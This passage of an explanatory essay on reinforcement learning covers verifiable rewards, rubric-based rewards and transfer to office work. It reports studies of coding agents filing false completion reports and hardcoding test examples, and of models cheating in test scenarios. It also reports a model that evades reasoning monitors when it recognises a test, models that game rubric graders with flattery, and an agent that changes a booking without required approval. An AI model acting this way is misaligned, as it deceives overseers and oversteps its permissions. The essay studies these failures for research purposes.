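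The success of the instructions suggests that the models can notice and report obstacles, and that what changed is how readily they do so. The instructions are only a partial remedy, because anyone who runs the model outside Codex has to write similar ones. OpenAI doesn't attribute the omissions to verifiable rewards, but a check that looks only at the final files gives the same score whether or not the agent mentions a missing input, so it gives the agent no reason to mention it.

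*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found false reports more directly, by comparing coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. The agents had been asked to build other agents, add features to existing ones, or raise an existing agent's score. The records contradicted claims of success in 6 of 42 reports on building a new agent and 3 of 19 on raising a score. All nine false reports claimed completion. No report that admitted partial failure was false.

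### Solutions that fit only the visible examples

*AgentSWE* also shows that coding agents can fit a check instead of doing the job. In each building task, an agent received a written requirement and two example cases, and it could test its work on the examples and see its scores. The team then ran the finished product on six hidden cases that covered parts of the requirement the examples left out.

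Eleven of the 50 building attempts ended with a score of 90 or more out of 100 on the examples. They averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50. A high score on the examples therefore did not indicate whether the product would work. One of the eleven had the two examples written directly into its code.

The pattern was similar when the agents had to raise an existing agent's score. On average, the version they chose gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on hidden cases drawn from the same pool. On PinchBench, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote instructions that used keywords to identify the visible kinds of task. The score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the hidden ones.

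Some of this is ordinary overfitting, which people also do when they have few examples. Two examples can't show everything a long requirement asks for, and the team chose the hidden cases partly to test what the examples omitted. The examples still helped. In a separate test on two tasks, providing two examples instead of none raised the hidden score by about 30 points, though two more added nothing. But the written requirement covered what the hidden cases would test, and in eight of ten feature-adding attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the finished product still violated a requirement that the feedback had identified as broken.

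Reading the code didn't expose the problem either, and reading is the only way to judge work that can't be run. A model judge reviewed the source code of every new agent, and products that scored zero on the hidden cases got an average code score of 44.2, compared with 45.8 for the rest.

Wang and colleagues tested five finished models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest OpenAI model in the set. They had no versions of the models from before RL, so they can't show that practice with tests caused the behaviour.

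### Training choices or verifiable training

Defenders of verifiable training can point to Gray Swan's results, in which OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the strongest coding agents, have the lowest cheating rates. All the leading developers use RL on checkable tasks, so if such training by itself made models cheat, their rates should be similar, and those two companies should have some of the highest. The rates also vary within one company. By the tracker's dates, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon came out six days apart, and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often. Defenders can therefore argue that a high rate reflects how a company trains its models, not the use of verifiers.

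The tracker supports the claim that heavy use of RL doesn't necessarily make a model cheat. It can't show that verifiers are harmless, because it measures only finished models. The o3 experiment examined a training run and found that RL increased the model's attention to its grader before any safety training. If RL raises the cheating rate and later training lowers it, a model can end at 0.8% or 60% depending on the strength of each effect.

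Two companies' own accounts fit that combination. In a report on cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says it has renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour and is expanding its alignment training. It also says that reducing reward hacking in RL gets harder as models advance, and that its pre-release checks hadn't indicated misalignment this severe. OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its model Sol. Both accounts suggest that companies can control the problem to some extent, but neither compares training with and without verifiable rewards.

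Choosing environments is part of verifiable training. Yao and colleagues found that defects are common in public training environments, and a model can learn to exploit any faulty check. Repairing the checks is a training choice, but one that verifiable training makes necessary.

Low rates may also be partly due to models recognising that they are being tested. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, but a model may still recognise an artificial scenario. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that follows its grader would behave best when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures doesn't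 establish that the earlier model is reliable across settings.

Separating the explanations would take an experiment like the math ones. Researchers would train copies of one base model on the same coding tasks, some with sound checks and some with a known share of faulty ones, and give half of each group the same safety training. They would then ask every copy to write up a failed experiment. If the copies trained with sound checks reported the failure as often as the base model, faulty checks would be the main cause. If they reported it less often, the cause would be scoring only the result, and fixing the checks wouldn't be enough.

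## Training directly on work without a checkable answer

Instead of relying only on transfer, developers can train a model directly on memos, research reports or stories, as long as something can score the attempts. If this still improves a model that has already trained on many coding tasks, the gain measures improvement that the coding tasks didn't produce. It doesn't measure how much the coding tasks helped, which would require a score from before the model trained on them.

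### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a developer wants a model to write due-diligence memos, which tell a buyer about the risks of acquiring a company. The usual method, rubric-based RL, works like this:

1. An expert or a strong model puts together a task, such as a folder of the company's accounts and contracts with a request for a memo.
2. The expert or model also writes criteria for this one task and gives each a weight.
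3. The model in training writes several memos.
4. A second model, the grader, reads each memo and marks every criterion as met or not met.
5. The training system turns the marks into a reward and updates the model, as it would after running tests on a bug fix.

The simplest reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

r = Σ w·c / Σ w

where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the memo meets it and 0 if not. A verifier's pass-or-fail score is the special case with a single criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from Scale AI, used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. With those weights, three memos about an invented company might score as follows:

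| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that one customer, whose contract ends in March, provides 41% of revenue | 1.0 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Recalculates profit without a one-off property sale | 0.7 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Compares the price with recent sales of similar companies | 0.3 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Avoids presenting the seller's forecast as fact | 0.9 | Met | Not met | Met |
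| **Reward** | | 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 | 1.3/2.9 = 0.45 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 |
| **Reward minus the average (0.67)** | | +0.23 | −0.22 | −0.01 |

Training makes memos like A more likely and memos like B less likely, and barely changes the likelihood of memos like C. But many buyers would prefer B to C, because C omits the one fact that could sink the purchase. In a weighted sum, several small merits can make up for such a serious omission.

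Some developers therefore add a bonus to the reward when an answer meets every criterion. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) used a reward of (share of criteria met + 0.5 if all are met) / 1.5 for some of its tasks. A memo that meets nine of ten criteria scores 0.6, and one that meets all ten scores 1. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, though this makes it harder to see why a memo lost points.

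The wording of the criteria matters at least as much as the arithmetic. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), a vendor's account of training a model for office work, gives the example of a note telling a board what it can approve now and what still needs a lawyer's clearance. A criterion that requires the exact phrase "sole forecast basis" rejects two of three complete answers because they use different words. A criterion that requires only "a useful forecast update for the board" also accepts three incomplete answers. A good criterion names the decision that the board can take and the one that it can't, without requiring specific wording.

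### Gains in medicine, documents and research reports

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. They used RL to train every version in the table except the first.

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
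| Grader's rating, with no rubric | 23.9 |
| Grader's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric by a model that hadn't seen a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8 |
| Rubric by a model that had seen a reference answer | 35.9 |

Rubrics clearly worked better than ratings given without criteria. They helped less when the model writing them had no reference answer, so part of their benefit comes from expert knowledge that someone already had. A strategy memo seldom comes with a reference answer. In the study's main experiments, using the same generic criteria for every prompt, such as conciseness, worked less well than writing criteria for each prompt.

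The same small model, GPT-4o mini, graded both the training and the tests, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly. A separate model trained on science provides safer evidence. Its accuracy on graduate-level multiple-choice questions was up to 7% higher in relative terms than with training on a rating alone.

In June 2026, *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* described rubric-based RL as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks. Mehta and Chen of Surge AI applied it to a larger model, NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super. They trained five copies, each on a different kind of expert-built task. Hidden tests scored the coding tasks, and a model graded the other four kinds, much as in Surge's earlier Corecraft training. The copy trained on questions about business documents met every criterion on 24.2% of GDP.pdf tasks, up from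 10.4% before the training.

An audit then found 49 broken criteria in GDP.pdf's published rubrics. After Mehta and Chen removed those and re-graded 27 others, the gain grew from 13.8 points to 18.6. Bad criteria can therefore make progress look smaller as well as larger. But here too, the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded both the training and the test.

Research reports pose another problem, because a grader may not know whether a report's facts are right or what it should have covered. *DR Tulu* (2025) has the rubric writer consult search results, and revises the rubrics as the agent improves. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) builds each question and its rubric together from one tree of evidence. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write the rubrics. On the one benchmark used for the comparison, agents trained with that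 model's rubrics wrote better reports than agents trained with general criteria written by people or with rubrics from GPT-5.

Toner couldn't tell whether OpenAI had learned to grade work without a checkable answer when it built its Deep Research agent. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the agent describes RL on browsing tasks, some of them open-ended and graded with rubrics. This shows that OpenAI used such grading, but not how much of the agent's skill came from it.

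### Stories scored by the real next chapter

Fiction is harder to break into criteria. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) used published novels instead of graders. The model read a sketch of the whole story, a summary of the chapters so far, character notes, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasoned and wrote a detailed plan for that next chapter. A frozen copy of the model measured how probable the published chapter was with and without the plan.

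The reward depended on how much the plan reduced perplexity, a measure that falls as the model gives higher probability to each actual word:

improvement = (perplexity without plan − perplexity with plan) / perplexity without plan × 100

Each plan's reward depended on how much it lowered the perplexity of the real chapter. The reward was 0 for a reduction below 0.05%, 0.5 for one from 0.05% up to 1%, 0.9 for one from 1% up to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. A plan that lowers perplexity from 20 to 19.7 reduces it by 1.5%, so its reward is 0.9. Before training, the average plan made the real chapter slightly less probable.

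Gurung and Lapata trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 22 books and tested it on four others. People who work in creative writing compared chapters in pairs. They preferred the trained model's chapters to the untrained model's 64.7% of the time when both planned first, and 76.5% of the time when the untrained model wrote without a plan. They also preferred the trained model's chapters 90% of the time to those of a model that was trained to imitate the novels' chapters and tended to repeat itself.

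Each figure rests on only about 20 comparisons. The first two would result from 11 and 13 wins out of 17 if three comparisons were ties. Coin flips would produce 11 or more wins out of 17 about one time in six, and 13 or more about one time in 40. So there is fair evidence that planning and training together help, but only weak evidence that training improves the plans. The reward correlated only loosely with readers' preferences (0.33), and readers nearly always preferred the real author's chapter to any model's.

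This training uses no grader, so the model can't earn reward by flattering one. However, the reward favours what one author happened to write, even though a chapter could continue well in many other ways. The method also needs a finished human work for every task, and good ones are easier to find among published novels than among confidential strategy memos.

### Ultramarine 1 Flash

Paper Instruments released Ultramarine 1 Flash in October 2026. The company started with a strong open model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and trained it with RL on artificial tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations. Scores rose on all six knowledge-work benchmarks the company used, by 4.1 points on average, and the model wrote 6.5% fewer tokens. Paper Instruments says that coding has consistently held the largest share of RL in published work of this kind. If that is also true of GLM-5.3 Flash, its training on code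 had left room for improvement on office work.

Paper Instruments considered training on records of real users' requests but decided against it. A user who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue without saying so. A reward based on that user's reaction would penalise a model that ranked the companies by market value, which is just as reasonable. Tasks written by experts avoid this problem but are expensive to produce in large numbers, so the company generated its tasks with models.

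The vendor reported these results for its own product. On its internal test, Ultramarine outscored Claude Fable 5 and cost $0.13 per task, against $8.19 for Fable 5. A company that writes both the training tasks and the test may unintentionally use the same style of criteria in both. Even taken at face value, the 4.1 points would be better evidence about transfer if compared with the result for a copy of GLM-5.3 Flash trained with the same effort on extra coding.

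### When a model learns its grader

Coding agents sometimes exploit faulty tests, and a model that trains on rubrics can exploit its grader in much the same way. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the grader's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias comes from anything that raises the grader's score without improving the work, such as length, flattery, or a closing statement that the memo meets all requirements. Training raises the sum of quality and bias, and when real improvements become hard to find, bias is easier to raise. The model is gaming the grader when bias keeps growing while quality stays flat or falls.

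*Rubric Dropout* (2026) scored the model's answers with both the training grader and a quality measure independent of that grader and its rubrics. The training score kept rising, while the independent score peaked and then fell. On a difficult part of HealthBench, the gap between them widened from 29% to as much as 44%. On ResearchQA, a second benchmark, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak. A grader that was merely too generous would inflate every score by a similar amount and couldn't make real quality fall. A developer who watched only the training score would have kept training past the best version of the model.

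Testing with a better grader catches only some of this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training grader's scores with those of three leading models from different companies, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree that it is. This exposes answers that fool the weaker grader. But the panel uses the same rubric, so a memo that meets every criterion and is still useless to the buyer would pass both the training grader and the panel.

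Developers have several defences:

- *Rubric Dropout* removes a random subset of the criteria at every training step, so that the model never practises against quite the same rubric twice.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.
- Mehta and Chen told their grader that an answer's own claims to have met a criterion aren't evidence.
- *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* trains without a grader. It did about as well as ordinary rubric-based RL on medicine and science questions, except when the RL used a more expensive grader.

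The last result suggests that the quality of the grader limits what direct training can achieve. If practice on code and math makes models better graders, it could therefore help open-ended work even where it doesn't directly improve the writing.

### What developers disclose about their mixes

Large developers use both kinds of training but are vague about the proportions. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says in the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) that RL covered "general, agentic, and coding domains" at several levels of reasoning effort. The abstract doesn't give the share of each domain or explain how Moonshot scored the general tasks. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), about an earlier model, is more specific. It describes combining rewards from verifiers with rewards based on the model's own grading of answers against rubrics.

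Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mix of software engineering, command-line work, math and science, competitive programming, web search, professional knowledge work and general tool use. Reflection scored the knowledge work with weighted rubrics that included penalties. The model made more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* instead describes a model that trains first through RL with verifiers, then learns from a panel of specialised teacher models. NVIDIA also trained the model on human preferences.

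Summaries of what companies disclose about their training differ somewhat. *RubricEM* (2026) describes the reports on commercial research agents, including OpenAI's, as mainly about imitation data and short questions with verifiable answers. The LongCat report emphasises the open-ended tasks in OpenAI's training. Both can be true if rubric-graded tasks were a small part of that training.

Mixing the two kinds of task is technically easy. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on checkable and partly checkable tasks in a single loop, using programs to score the criteria that programs can check. A survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a study in which combining verifier and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. This is some evidence that training with rubrics adds something that practice on checkable tasks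 doesn't.

### Weak transfer, or a useful addition to it

Developers may train directly on knowledge work because they find transfer too weak to rely on, or because transfer already provides most of the skill and direct training adds the rest. Mehta and Chen's results allow a partial test of these explanations. They ran two of their copies on AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks that a program scores. One copy had practised using a simulated company's mail, calendar and files, which is similar to the test. The other had only answered questions about PDF documents.

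| Change on AutomationBench (points) | Document practice | Tool-use practice | Document gain as a share of tool-use gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | +8.0 | +12.7 | 63% |
| Outcome score, which is 0 if the agent breaks any rule | +7.8 | +17.6 | 44% |
| Share of required checks met | +15.4 | +20.6 | 75% |
| Tasks on which the agent broke at least one rule | +5.3 | −4.8 | Opposite direction |

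A program did the scoring, so none of these gains can come from flattering a grader. Document practice transferred well to finding information and completing the required steps, but it also made the agent more likely to do something forbidden. The tool-use rewards were zero or negative when an agent changed something it wasn't supposed to, and the document tasks gave it no comparable practice.

Kundu and Milletari (2026), at Microsoft, found something similar in *ThinkingBox* when they trained an agent on such restrictions directly. In 15 of 20 attempts before the training, their support agent changed a $1,450 hotel booking without the manager's approval that company policy required. They based the reward on a check of the records the agent left behind. After 50 steps of RL on other tasks, the agent left the booking alone all 20 times. The number of the benchmark's 507 tasks that it completed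 in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. This also shows that some work looks uncheckable only because people judge what the agent says, when a program could inspect what it did.

This evidence favors the second reading for general working skills and the first for knowing what a particular job forbids. However, the transfer was from grader-scored documents to program-scored office work, while developers are concerned with transfer in the other direction. Mehta and Chen tested the coding-trained copy only on coding benchmarks, so they didn't measure whether it had improved at documents.

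Developers' spending is consistent with both readings, as it was in the dispute between Patel and Amodei. An experiment could distinguish them by giving copies of one model different amounts of coding practice, then the same rubric training on memos. If coding practice already builds most of the skills needed for memos, the copies with more of it should have higher memo scores before the rubric training and improve less during it. If every copy improves by about the same amount, the rubric training is adding something that coding practice doesn't.
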